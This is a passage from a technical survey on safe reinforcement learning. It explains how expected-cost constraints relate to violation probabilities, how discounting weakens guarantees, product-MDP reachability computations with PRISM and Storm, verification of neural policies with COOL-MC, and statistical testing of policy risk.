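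Whether the objection is right depends on how the cost is defined. Suppose each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, without discounting. Under one policy, 1% of runs have 50 unsafe steps and the rest have none. Under a second policy, 50% of runs have one unsafe step and the rest have none. Both policies have an expected cost of 0.5, but their violation probabilities are 1% and 50%. No limit on expected cost can therefore accept the first policy and reject the second.

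Limiting the expected number of unsafe steps can still give a valid guarantee. Every run with a violation has at least one unsafe step, so the violation probability is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps, and limiting that number to 0.01 limits the probability to 1%. However, this can rule out acceptable policies. The first policy above respects a 1% risk limit, but its expected count is 50 times too high. If its bad runs stayed equally long, only one run in 5,000 could be bad for the policy to meet the 0.01 limit.

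Chen and colleagues prove that, in their formulation, this caution reduces return by at most $\hat\lambda\,\delta\,T/(T+1)$, where $\delta$ is their risk limit, $T$ is the last step, and $\hat\lambda$ is roughly the rate at which the best return rises as the designer loosens the cost limit. If $\hat\lambda$ is 200 and the risk limit is 1%, the loss is at most 2 units of return. The proof assumes that the learner can represent every memoryless policy. The bound allows a larger loss in difficult tasks, since $\hat\lambda$ is large exactly when the cost limit is hard to meet.

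Limiting the average share of unsafe steps to 1% is much weaker. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that such an average limit is necessary but not sufficient for safety over a whole run. A policy with 10 unsafe steps in every 1,000-step run would meet the 1% limit.

A different cost removes this problem. If the cost is 1 at the first violation and 0 at every other step, the undiscounted total for a run is 1 if the run contains a violation and 0 otherwise, so the expected total is the probability of a violation. *TraCeS* (2025) uses the same identity for runs labeled only "acceptable" or "unacceptable". With this cost, $\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] \le 0.01$ and "the violation probability is at most 1%" are the same constraint, so the objection that the first holds only in expectation does not apply.

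To count only the first violation in an episode, the cost function must distinguish it from later ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) does this with two special states. A run that becomes unsafe enters the first, which has a cost of 1, and then moves to the second, which has a cost of 0 and which it never leaves. For a regular safety property, the automaton already records whether a violation has occurred, so the designer only has to assign the cost to the transition *into* the "violated" state. If every step spent in that state had a cost of 1, a violation at step 10 of a 1,000-step episode would have a total cost of 990.

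Mestres and colleagues write that cumulative costs and probability limits are not equivalent. This doesn't contradict the point above, because they consider a cost that depends on the current state and counts every unsafe step. Meeting a limit on that cost is sufficient for meeting the probability limit, but not necessary.

The rest of the objection is mostly about algorithms. In the list by Wachi and colleagues, only one of the 18 algorithms that learn online under an expected-cost limit guarantees safety during training. Most of the others guarantee nothing about safety, even after training. That is a serious weakness, but changing the constraint from an expected cost to a probability would not fix it. Goodall and Belardinelli also object that a CMDP does not guarantee that unsafe events never occur, but neither does their own constraint whenever $\epsilon$ is above zero.

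Counting unsafe steps has a practical advantage over recording only whether a run was unsafe, because a signal that appears at most once per run, and in very few runs, gives the learner little information. When Mestres and colleagues trained a humanoid robot and a drone, the exact probability constraint tended to stall learning, they suspect because its signal is so sparse. They instead used a smoothed version of the step count, which also rewards the robot for staying away from the boundary of the safe region.

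### The effect of discounting

The expected cost equals the violation probability only if $\gamma_c = 1$. With a smaller discount factor, a violation at step $t$ counts as $\gamma_c^t$ instead of 1, so late violations add little to the expected cost, just as they add little to a discounted penalty. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, a policy that violates the requirement at step 500 of *every* run has a violation probability of 100% but an expected discounted cost of only 0.0066, which meets a limit of 0.01. Any policy whose violations all happen at step 459 or later also meets this limit.

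If every run had a 1% chance of ending after each step, the discounted cost with $\gamma_c = 0.99$ would be the probability that a violation happens before the run ends. Such runs would last about 100 steps on average, so the constraint is mainly about the early part of a run. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this random-horizon interpretation for a related quantity, the discounted probability of safely reaching a base. Wagener and colleagues similarly describe their constraint as an average of the probability of staying safe over all horizons, with less weight on longer ones.

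This quantity may be what a designer wants if missions end at random, but it is the wrong one for a robot that has to work through a 1,000-step shift.

Discounting is popular because it makes the mathematics easier. With $\gamma_c < 1$, the equation that relates the value of a state to the values of its successors has a unique bounded solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess. Discounting also doesn't change the constraint when the limit is zero, because every violation has a positive weight, so the discounted cost is zero exactly when the violation probability is zero.

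For limits above zero, Mestres and colleagues calculated how much of the guarantee is lost. They consider episodes with steps $0$ to $T$ and a discounted version of the step count, with the cost limit set so that it would guarantee a violation probability of at most $\epsilon$ without discounting. With discounting, the guaranteed bound becomes $\epsilon\,\kappa(\gamma)$, where

$$\kappa(\gamma) = \frac{1 - \gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^T}$$

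Suppose the risk limit is 1% and $T = 500$, about the length of an episode in their humanoid experiments. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the guarantee weakens only slightly, to 1.3%. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it weakens to 30%, and if the episodes are twice as long, the bound is far above 100% and so useless. Dividing the cost allowance by $\kappa(\gamma)$ restores the original guarantee, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 500$ this leaves the agent only a thirtieth of the allowance.

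The simplest remedy is to leave violations undiscounted. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) recommends a discount factor of 1 for violations when episodes are sure to end, so that distant but inevitable violations keep their full weight. For runs that never end, Omidi and colleagues use the long-run average reward, as Alur and colleagues do. *RECREG* uses a special form of discounting that gives every violating run the same penalty, however late the violation occurs.

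The designer can still discount the reward. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, maximise a discounted return subject to an undiscounted limit on the violation probability. They point out that with two different discount factors, the best policy may have to take the history of the run into account.

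## Turning the constraint into a reachability probability and computing it

If the designer knows every transition probability of the environment, a program can compute a policy's violation probability without running the agent. The requirement concerns whole traces, but the standard algorithms for MDPs work on single states. Running the automaton alongside the environment solves this problem, because each state then also records whether a violation has happened.

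### The product MDP

The combined model is called the product MDP. For an environment with states $S$ and a DFA with states $Q$, it has the following parts:

- Its states are the pairs $(s, q)$ with $s$ in $S$ and $q$ in $Q$.
- Its start state is $(s_0, \delta(q_0, L(s_0)))$, where $L$ is the labelling function. The automaton has already read the label of $s_0$.
- From $(s, q)$, action $a$ leads to $(s', \delta(q, L(s')))$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. All other transitions have probability zero.
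- A pair $(s, q)$ is unsafe if $q$ is an accepting state of the DFA.

The actions and rewards are those of the environment.

The start state must account for the label at step 0, which is easy to overlook. In the second example run for Seaquest, the submarine starts at the surface, dives, and comes up without a diver at step 5. If the automaton for the surfacing rule skipped the label at step 0, it would stay in "waiting" for the whole dive and then move to "afloat" instead of "violated". Goodall and Belardinelli list the initial pairs with the automaton still in $q_0$, but their formula for the safety probability correctly starts after the first label.

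For any policy, the probability of violating the safety property in the environment provably equals the probability of reaching an unsafe state in the product.

1. Each run has exactly one automaton run. For an environment run $s_0 a_0 s_1 a_1 \ldots$, let $z_0 = \delta(q_0, L(s_0))$ and $z_{t+1} = \delta(z_t, L(s_{t+1}))$. A DFA has exactly one next state for each label, so the $z_t$ are the only possible automaton states. The environment run therefore corresponds to exactly one product run, $(s_0, z_0)\, a_0\, (s_1, z_1)\, a_1 \ldots$, and deleting the $z_t$ gives the environment run back.
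2. The automaton does not change the probabilities. A finite beginning of a run has the same action and transition probabilities in the product MDP as in the environment, so it is equally likely in both. The probabilities of finite beginnings determine the probability of a violation.
3. The same runs count as violations. The DFA accepts exactly the bad prefixes, so $(s_t, z_t)$ is unsafe exactly when the labels up to step $t$ form a bad prefix.

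Therefore

$$\Pr_\pi(\text{violation}) = \Pr_\pi^{\otimes}(\text{reach an unsafe state}),$$

where $\otimes$ marks the product MDP. The right-hand side is called a reachability probability, and algorithms for computing it are much older than safe reinforcement learning.

A policy on the product may use both $s$ and $q$. In the environment, it runs the automaton as its memory. With this memory, a policy can sometimes meet a risk limit that no policy using only $s$ can meet. No further memory is needed to minimize the violation probability, because some deterministic policy that uses only the current $s$ and $q$ achieves the minimum.

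### A machine that may overheat once

As an invented example, suppose a machine runs for 10 steps. At each step the agent chooses "fast", which earns a reward of 1 and overheats the machine with probability 0.1, or "slow", which earns 0 and never overheats it. A run is safe if the machine overheats at most once.

The only atom is "hot", which is in the label after a step that overheated the machine. The DFA has three states:

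$$\text{none} \xrightarrow{\ \text{hot}\ } \text{once} \xrightarrow{\ \text{hot}\ } \text{violated}$$

It starts in "none". A label without "hot" leaves the state unchanged, and no label leads out of "violated".

An environment state records the number of steps so far and whether the last step overheated the machine. The overheating record has no effect on what happens next, so the product needs only the step number and the automaton state. That makes 11 × 3 = 33 pairs, of which 30 are reachable. The other three are impossible because, for instance, the machine cannot have overheated twice after one step.

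Suppose the agent always chooses "fast". Let $v_k(q)$ be the probability of a violation by the end of the run when $k$ steps are left and the automaton is in state $q$. With no steps left, $v_0(\text{none}) = v_0(\text{once}) = 0$, and $v_k(\text{violated}) = 1$ for every $k$. Otherwise

$$v_k(\text{once}) = 0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9\, v_{k-1}(\text{once})$$

$$v_k(\text{none}) = 0.1\, v_{k-1}(\text{once}) + 0.9\, v_{k-1}(\text{none})$$

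| Steps left | Violation probability from "none" | Violation probability from "once" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.190 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.081 | 0.410 |
| 9 | 0.225 | 0.613 |
| 10 | **0.264** | 0.651 |

The violation probability of always choosing "fast" is therefore 0.264. This case is simple enough to check directly. The chance of no overheating in 10 steps is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$ and the chance of exactly one is $10 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^9 \approx 0.387$, so the chance of two or more is 1 − 0.349 − 0.387 = 0.264.

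Always choosing "slow" has a violation probability of 0 but earns nothing. Finding the policy that earns the most under a limit between these two values is harder than computing the risk of a given policy.

### The risk of a given policy

With a fixed policy, no choices remain, and the product MDP becomes a Markov chain, in which each state has a single probability distribution over next states. The recursion above is a repeated multiplication by the transition matrix of this chain. With the states in the order "none", "once", "violated", the matrix for "fast" is

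$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.9 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the top right entry of its tenth power is 0.264. The same method works for any fixed number of steps.

If runs have no fixed length, the violation probabilities solve a system of linear equations, with one unknown $x_s$ for each product state:

$$x_s = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is unsafe} \\ 0 & \text{if no unsafe state is reachable from } s \\ \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s' \mid s)\, x_{s'} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

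Suppose the machine's shift ends with probability 0.1 after each step, instead of after exactly 10 steps. A step neither overheats the machine nor ends the shift with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so always choosing "fast" gives

$$x_{\text{once}} = 0.1 + 0.81\, x_{\text{once}}, \qquad x_{\text{none}} = 0.09\, x_{\text{once}} + 0.81\, x_{\text{none}}$$

The solution is $x_{\text{once}} \approx 0.526$ and $x_{\text{none}} \approx 0.249$. The shift still lasts 10 steps on average, and the risk is close to the earlier 0.264.

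The middle line of the definition is necessary because the machine stays off forever once the shift has ended. Without that line, the sum would give $x_{\text{off}} = x_{\text{off}}$, which every number solves.

### The minimum violation probability

Before training an agent, a designer may want to know whether any policy can meet the limit. For this, one needs the minimum violation probability $\beta(s)$, the lowest that any policy can achieve from $s$. It equals 1 in unsafe states, and everywhere else it satisfies

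$$\beta(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, \beta(s')$$

This equation can have many solutions, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that the correct one is the smallest. Suppose the overheating machine runs forever. In the state "once", the equation becomes

$$\beta = \min(0.1 + 0.9\beta,\ \beta),$$

with "fast" on the left and "slow" on the right. Every number from 0 to 1 is a solution. The true value is 0, because the agent can choose "slow" forever.

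A graph search can find all states from which the agent can avoid a violation with certainty. The search starts with all states that are not unsafe. It repeatedly removes every state in which each action has some chance of leading to an unsafe or removed state, until no more can be removed. In each remaining state, at least one action is sure to lead to a remaining state, so a policy that always picks such an action never violates the requirement. From a removed state, every policy has a positive violation probability. The search depends only on which transitions are possible, so an error in the size of a positive probability cannot affect the result. If the risk limit is zero, this search is enough to decide whether the limit is achievable.

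Three standard methods compute the values of the other states. The most common, value iteration, starts with 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others, and repeatedly replaces each value with the right-hand side of the equation for $\beta$. After $k$ rounds, the value of a state is the lowest probability of a violation within $k$ steps.

Policy iteration starts with a policy and computes its violation probabilities from the linear equations. It then switches actions in every state where another action would lower the violation probability, and repeats the computation and the switching until no switch would lower it.

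Linear programming finds all the values at once. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, give the linear programme for the highest probability of reaching a set of states. For the lowest, one reverses the inequalities and the direction of optimisation:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_s x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_s \le \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, x_{s'} \ \text{ for every action } a$$

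Unsafe states have the value 1, and states in the set from the graph search have the value 0. The constraints apply to all other states.

### Why value iteration can stop too early

Value iteration approaches the true probabilities from below, because after $k$ rounds it has counted only violations within $k$ steps. The values can still be far too low when they hardly change between rounds, so the obvious rule of stopping at that point is unreliable.

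Suppose a patrolling robot has a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision at each step and an equal chance of reaching its dock, where it stays. It will eventually do one or the other, so the probability of a collision is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and the first round raises the value to 0.0000001. If the program is set to stop when no value changes by more than 0.000001, it stops after this round and reports a collision probability of 0.0000001 instead of 0.5.

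A rule based on the relative change works better but also fails. With the same threshold, the program stops after about 900,000 rounds and returns 0.083.

The mistake is dangerous because the program understates the risk. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), popular tools had this weakness until about a decade ago. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that the problem occurs in practical benchmarks as well as in artificial examples such as the robot.

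Interval iteration fixes this by also computing an upper bound, using a second sequence that starts at 1 instead of 0 and approaches the true value from above. After one round, the bounds for the robot are 0.0000001 and 0.9999999, which shows that the computation has barely begun. The program stops only when the two bounds are close together. Before iterating, the program must set the values of the states from the graph search to 0 so that the upper sequence comes down to the true minimum. Otherwise the machine that runs forever would stay at 1, since $\min(0.1 + 0.9 \cdot 1,\ 1) = 1$.

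Interval iteration can be slow. For the robot, it needs about 69 million rounds to bring the bounds within 0.000001 of each other. Several newer methods find a good upper bound sooner:

- Sound value iteration also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided after $k$ steps. In the robot example, half of the runs decided in the first step are collisions, and the same is true of every later step. The method can therefore conclude after one round that the probability is 0.5.
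- Optimistic value iteration, which *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) summarises, first runs ordinary value iteration for a while. It then adds a small margin to the result and tests whether this guess is an upper bound. The test is to apply the update once more. If no value goes up, the guess is a valid upper bound. For the robot, every guess above 0.5 passes and every guess below 0.5 fails, so the premature answer of 0.0000001 plus a small margin would fail and the iteration would continue.
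- *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) guesses the values of selected states, verifies each guess as a lower or upper bound, and uses it to tighten the bounds of the other states.

For their shield, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also need upper bounds that pass the test for optimistic value iteration. They cite Hartmanns and Kaminski (2020) for the finding that none of interval, sound and optimistic value iteration is clearly the fastest overall. In *The revised practitioner’s guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) compared the main algorithms on three benchmark sets and concluded that value iteration, including the optimistic variant, is a sensible default, although other algorithms are preferable in some settings.

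Suppose the risk limit is 1%. If the upper bound on the minimum violation probability is 0.9%, some policy meets the limit. If the lower bound is 1.1%, no policy does. If the limit falls between the bounds, as it does when they are 0.9% and 1.1%, the program has to continue.

### How the cost grows

The product has at most $|S| \cdot |Q|$ states, and one round of value iteration does a small amount of work for each transition. An environment with 10,000 states, five actions and four possible next states per action has 200,000 transitions. With the 32-state automaton for the Seaquest deadline, the product has up to 6.4 million transitions. Merging all unsafe states into one reduces this a little, and is possible because nothing that happens after a violation matters.

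Linear programming takes time polynomial in the size of the product. Hartmanns and colleagues note that policy iteration and the variants of value iteration generally take exponential time in the worst case, but most tools entered in competitions use value iteration because it is usually fast. For requirements written as formulas, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives the overall complexity as doubly exponential in the size of the formula and polynomial in the size of the MDP.

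The computation is polynomial in the size of the MDP, but the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of things the model describes. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models the maintenance of three bridges, each with a condition on a ten-point scale and four possible maintenance actions. The conditions alone have 1,000 combinations, and there are 64 joint actions. Ten such bridges would have ten billion combinations of conditions and more than a million joint actions. For many practical problems, the size of the environment is therefore a bigger obstacle than the size of the automaton.

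### PRISM and Storm

Programs that do these calculations are called probabilistic model checkers. PRISM and Storm, both free and open source, are the two that appear most often in work on safe reinforcement learning.

Development of PRISM began at the University of Birmingham in 1998, and by 2024 its developers counted more than 400 case studies, according to PRISM (2024). Its input language has become a de facto standard that Storm also accepts. The overheating machine takes only a few lines:

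```
mdp
module machine
  step : [0..10] init 0;
  heat : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 = none, 1 = once, 2 = violated
  [fast] step<10 & heat<2 -> 0.1 : (step'=step+1) & (heat'=heat+1)
                           + 0.9 : (step'=step+1);
  [slow] step<10 & heat<2 -> (step'=step+1);
  [done] step=10 | heat=2 -> true;
endmodule
label "unsafe" = heat=2;
```

Each line that starts with an action in square brackets gives the condition for the action to be available, then its possible effects and their probabilities. The variable `heat` is the state of the automaton, so this is already the product MDP. The query `Pmin=? [ F "unsafe" ]` returns the minimum violation probability, which is 0. The query `Pmax=? [ F "unsafe" ]` returns the maximum, 0.264, which results from always choosing "fast".

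For an LTL requirement, the designer can enter the formula as the query instead of writing the automaton into the model, and the tool then builds the automaton and the product. Writing the automaton as a variable in the model also works for regular properties that LTL cannot express.

The current version of PRISM (2026) is 4.11, released on 9 October 2026. Among other things, it adds linear programming for MDPs to the engine that stores states explicitly, and it can export a policy together with the Markov chain the policy produces.

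The newest release of Storm is version 1.14.0, from 20 August 2026 (Storm, 2026). It adds support for the optimisation solver HiGHS and full support for UMB, a model file format that PRISM can also read and write. Optimistic value iteration has been the default for sound computations since version 1.5.0 (Storm, 2020), and version 1.11.0 added guessing value iteration (Storm, 2025). Researchers often use Storm through its Python package, stormpy, which makes it easy to call the model checker from a learning program.

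Volk and colleagues give some timings for Storm. Their example is a children's board game in which the players try to collect all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The model has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. They computed the highest possible probability of winning with three algorithms:

| Algorithm | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 0.6313573 | 0.015 s |
| Optimistic value iteration | 0.6313577 | 0.018 s |
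| Policy iteration | 0.6313573 | 0.24 s |

The sound method was therefore almost as fast as ordinary value iteration on this model. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision from 0.000001 to 0.1, Storm returned 0.58, which is too low but within that precision.

Models often contain a lot of repetition, which the tools can use. Merging states with equivalent behaviour reduced the number of states in the orchard model by 95%. Storm can also store the transitions as decision diagrams, which help with large automata too. The diagram for the 44,954 transitions has only 946 nodes.

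### Checking a trained neural policy

The tool COOL-MC connects trained neural network policies to Storm by evaluating the network one state at a time. It begins at the start state, computes the network's action there, and adds only the states to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. Storm then computes the violation probability from the resulting Markov chain of the policy. For a regular safety property, the model has to include the automaton state, which the network can also take as an input.

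*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) points out that this method works for networks of any size, since it only needs their outputs. However, the states and actions must be discrete, and the policy may depend only on the model's current state.

COOL-MC can show how far a policy is from the safest possible one. In Gross's bridge model, a trained policy had a violation probability of 3.5% over 20 years, while the minimum was 0%, so the risk came from the policy, not the environment. The deterioration rates were artificial, so the 3.5% is not an estimate for real bridges.

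*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) argues that this approach scales better than computing an optimal policy on the full MDP, because it builds only the states that the policy reaches and leaves no choices for the model checker to resolve. Measurements by Gross and Spieker suggest that this advantage depends heavily on the policy. They checked policies that sample actions from probabilities given by a neural network, on three small games. The two games with the largest models were Crazy Climber, in which a player climbs a wall while avoiding falling objects, and Avoidance, in which an agent avoids two moving obstacles for 100 steps.

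| Game | What they built | States | Transitions | Time | Collision probability of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber | likeliest action only | 8,192 | 32,768 | 146 s | 0 |
| Crazy Climber | all actions of the policy | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1,313 s | 1 |
| Crazy Climber | full MDP, no policy | 40,960 | 385,024 | 0.4 s | – |
| Avoidance | likeliest action only | 625 | 8,698 | 1.5 s | 0.84 |
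| Avoidance | all actions of the policy | 15,625 | 892,165 | 1,325 s | 0.84 |
| Avoidance | full MDP, no policy | 15,625 | 1,529,185 | 2.0 s | – |

The random policies reached every state of the full MDP, so the chain had just as many states, and building it took hundreds or thousands of times longer than building and checking the full MDP. Building the chain took about 0.03 seconds per state in Crazy Climber, while checking it took negligible time. The approach saves work when a policy stays in a small part of a huge environment, as a deterministic policy often does. An agent that is still exploring may give every action a positive probability, in which case it can reach every state.

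The Crazy Climber results also show that checking only a stochastic policy's most likely actions is unsafe. Those actions never lead to a collision, but the full policy collides with probability 1 because runs have no step limit and its less likely actions eventually cause a collision.

Testing a policy's choices one state at a time can be just as misleading. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) used COOL-MC to check small networks whose weights a language model had written directly, on models with up to 16,496 states. In one task, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states but met the requirement with probability 1. After the language model edited the weights to correct the wrong choices, the network was optimal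 in 98.4% of the states but met the requirement with probability 0. The few remaining errors were in states that mattered for the requirement, unlike most of the earlier ones.

Such a result holds only for the model that the tool checked. Gross also took six networks that completed two taxi jobs with probability 1 and checked them, unchanged, on a version with three jobs. Four again succeeded with probability 1, but the other two had probability 0 of success. The two models are identical up to the end of the second job, so checking the two-job model could not have revealed the failure.

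## Checking the constraint when the environment is unknown

The calculations in the previous section need every transition probability, and a learner normally starts without them. Someone who can run the policy and observe the labels can use statistical model checking instead. This method runs the system many times, checks each trace with the automaton, and uses the number of runs with a violation to infer something about the violation probability.

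### Testing a frozen policy

The method is simplest if the policy stays the same, the runs are independent and each run has a fixed number of steps. Suppose a designer wants to show that the violation probability is at most 1% and sees no violation in $N$ runs. If the violation probability were above 1%, the chance of this result would be below $0.99^N$, which first drops below 5% at $N = 299$. So 299 violation-free runs support "at most 1%" with 95% confidence. For a risk limit $\epsilon$ and a confidence error $\delta$, the required number is

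$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ this is about $3/\epsilon$, so checking a limit of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean runs. The formula does not depend on the size of the environment, so a policy for a huge video game needs no more test runs than a policy for a small grid.

A good policy can easily fail this test. A policy with a true violation probability of 0.5%, well within the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a violation. A longer test can allow a few violations. Either 473 runs with at most one violation or 628 runs with at most two would support the same conclusion. The designer has to choose the number of runs before seeing the results.

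Estimating the violation probability takes far more runs than showing that it is small. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the observed share of violations $\hat v$ is off by $\eta$ or more:

$$\Pr(|\hat v - v| \ge \eta) \le 2e^{-2N\eta^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\eta^2}$$

is enough. For an error of at most 0.005 with 95% confidence, this gives about 73,800 runs.

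Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful because it requires the same number of runs whatever the true probability is. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval instead, which uses the exact binomial distribution. To estimate the probability to within 0.01, it needs at most 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's inequality. The saving is much larger when violations are rare. If a first batch of runs shows that the violation probability is at most 2%, using half of the 5% allowed error probability, a second batch of roughly 4,000 runs is enough to estimate it to within 0.005.

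The interval in most textbooks, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for rare violations. After 299 runs without a violation, its width is zero. If the true violation probability is 1%, a 299-run test has about a 20% chance of producing an interval entirely below 1%, although the nominal error is 5%. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of statistical model checkers and found that such intervals were common. Of ten tools that let the user choose the precision of an estimated probability, only two used a method with a valid guarantee, and PRISM's simulation engine, in the version they examined, was not one of them.

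### Testing again and again

The policy changes during training, and a designer may want to test it at, say, 100 checkpoints and deploy one that passes. With 299 runs per test, a policy with a 2% violation probability passes 0.24% of the time. But if all 100 checkpoints have that violation probability, the chance that at least one passes is 21%. If their violation probabilities are all just above 1%, the chance is over 99%.

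The simplest correction divides the confidence error equally among the tests. Each checkpoint gets $\delta = 0.05/100 = 0.0005$ and needs 757 clean runs, or 75,700 runs in total. Each test needs only about two and a half times as many runs as before because the number of runs depends on the logarithm of $\delta$.

Repeatedly checking a single policy causes the same problem. Almost any policy will eventually produce 299 clean runs in a row if testing continues until it does. A policy with a 2% violation probability takes about 21,000 runs on average. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a procedure recomputes an ordinary confidence interval as the data come in, some stopping rules produce a wrong interval with probability one.

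A confidence sequence is a sequence of intervals, one after each run. The probability that *all* of them contain the true value is at least $1-\delta$, so any stopping rule is allowed. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) describes how to construct one from imaginary bets. For the 1% limit, the designer starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the violation probability is 1% or more. One such bet multiplies the stake by 1.005 after each clean run and by 0.505 after each violation. If the hypothesis is true, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The designer can therefore check the stake after each run and stop as soon as it reaches 20. This takes 601 clean runs, plus about 137 more for each violation. A larger bet reaches 20 after 299 clean runs but loses the whole stake at the first violation.

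### Bounding the risk of an untested policy

These tests certify a policy only after it has run, possibly with violations. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, derive a bound that holds before the first run. They start from a base policy that has already passed a test and limit how far the new policy may depart from it. In every state, the new policy may give each action at most $\alpha$ times the probability that the base policy gives it. For episodes of $T$ steps,

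$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} \le \epsilon_{\text{base}}\,\alpha^T$$

The probability of a run is a product of environment factors, which are the same for both policies, and $T$ policy factors, each of which can grow by at most a factor of $\alpha$. The probability of each violating run, and therefore the total probability of a violation, can grow by at most a factor of $\alpha^T$, whatever the transition probabilities are.

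To enforce the ratio during training, Cloete and colleagues replace the agent's action distribution at each step with the closest permitted one. The bound then covers every policy the agent runs while it learns, so one test of the base policy replaces the 100 separate tests above.

The exponent makes the bound very cautious. In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within a time limit without touching a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy indicated a violation probability of at most 0.9%. Cloete and colleagues had already slowed the controller tenfold and cut the episodes to 21 steps to keep $T$ small, but the bound still rises to about 10% at $\alpha = 1.12$ and to about 100% at $\alpha = 1.25$. A ratio of 1.12 lets the probability of an action rise only from 5% to 5.6%, and it shortened the average successful episode only from 14.0 to 13.7 steps. With 1,000-step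 episodes, the ratio would have to stay below 1.0024 to keep the bound from growing more than tenfold.

The real risk grew much more slowly than the bound. As the bound rose from 0.9% to 100%, 1,000 test runs at each setting supported limits on the real risk of around 2.5%. For the policy trained with the ratio enforced, the limit was still around 2.5% at $\alpha = 100$, where successful episodes were about 14% shorter than under the base policy. The method can therefore find good policies that its bound cannot certify. A policy trained without regard to the hazard and restricted only afterwards was even faster at $\alpha = 100$, but it violated the requirement far more often.

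### Learning the transition probabilities

Another approach is to estimate the environment's transition probabilities and then compute the violation probability, treating the estimates as exact. The same data can then be used to evaluate any policy, including the safest one, before anyone runs it. The automaton's transitions are known, so they don't need to be estimated. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024), which discusses this kind of estimation, calls the statistics in the leading algorithms quite naive.

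The estimates are never exact, so the designer needs to know how their errors affect the result. The usual measure of error is the total variation distance $d$, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment give to any set of next states. If the two start in the same state and follow the same policy, one can couple their random draws so that, whenever they are in the same state, both move to the same next state with probability at least $1-d$. The two runs then separate within $H$ steps with probability at most $Hd$. Until they separate, they have the same labels, so their probabilities of a violation within $H$ steps differ by at most $Hd$.

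The error in the estimated risk can grow linearly with the number of steps. If the model assigns zero probability to a collision and the true risk is 0.00025 per step, the risk over 20 steps is almost exactly 20 × 0.00025 = 0.5%. Goodall and Belardinelli prove this linear growth for *RECREG*, but the next step of their argument assumes only half as much growth, which this example contradicts. Their conclusion still holds when the model checker computes probabilities exactly, because the test for accepting an action leaves enough margin. When the checker samples runs from the learned model instead, the margin should be one and a half times as large.

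Their guarantee for the version with a learned model requires the agent to visit every state-action pair at least

$$O\!\left(\frac{H^2}{\epsilon'^2}\,|S|\,\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}\right)$$

times. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\epsilon'$ is the error they allow in the violation probability. An inequality by Tsachy Weissman and colleagues supplies the hidden constant. After $n$ visits, the total variation distance is $p$ or more with probability at most $(2^{|S|}-2)\,e^{-2np^2}$. Each distance may be at most $p = \epsilon'/H$, and the bound has to hold for all pairs together, so

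$$n \ge \frac{1}{2p^2}\,\ln\frac{|S||A|\,(2^{|S|}-2)}{\delta}$$

With 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 20, $\epsilon' = 0.005$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the largest permitted distance is 0.00025 and the logarithm is 78.3. This gives about 626 million visits to each of the 400 state-action pairs, or 250 billion steps in total. The constant printed in Goodall and Belardinelli's proof is four times as large, which gives 2.5 billion visits per pair.

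Running 250 billion steps would take about three days in a simulator that runs a million steps per second and can start from any state, but almost 800 years on a robot that takes ten steps per second. An error of 0.005 is also often too large, because the theorem requires $\epsilon'$ to be smaller than the risk limit for a single step. If a 1% limit for a 20-step run allows 0.05% per step, the error must be below 0.0005, which requires at least a hundred times as many visits.

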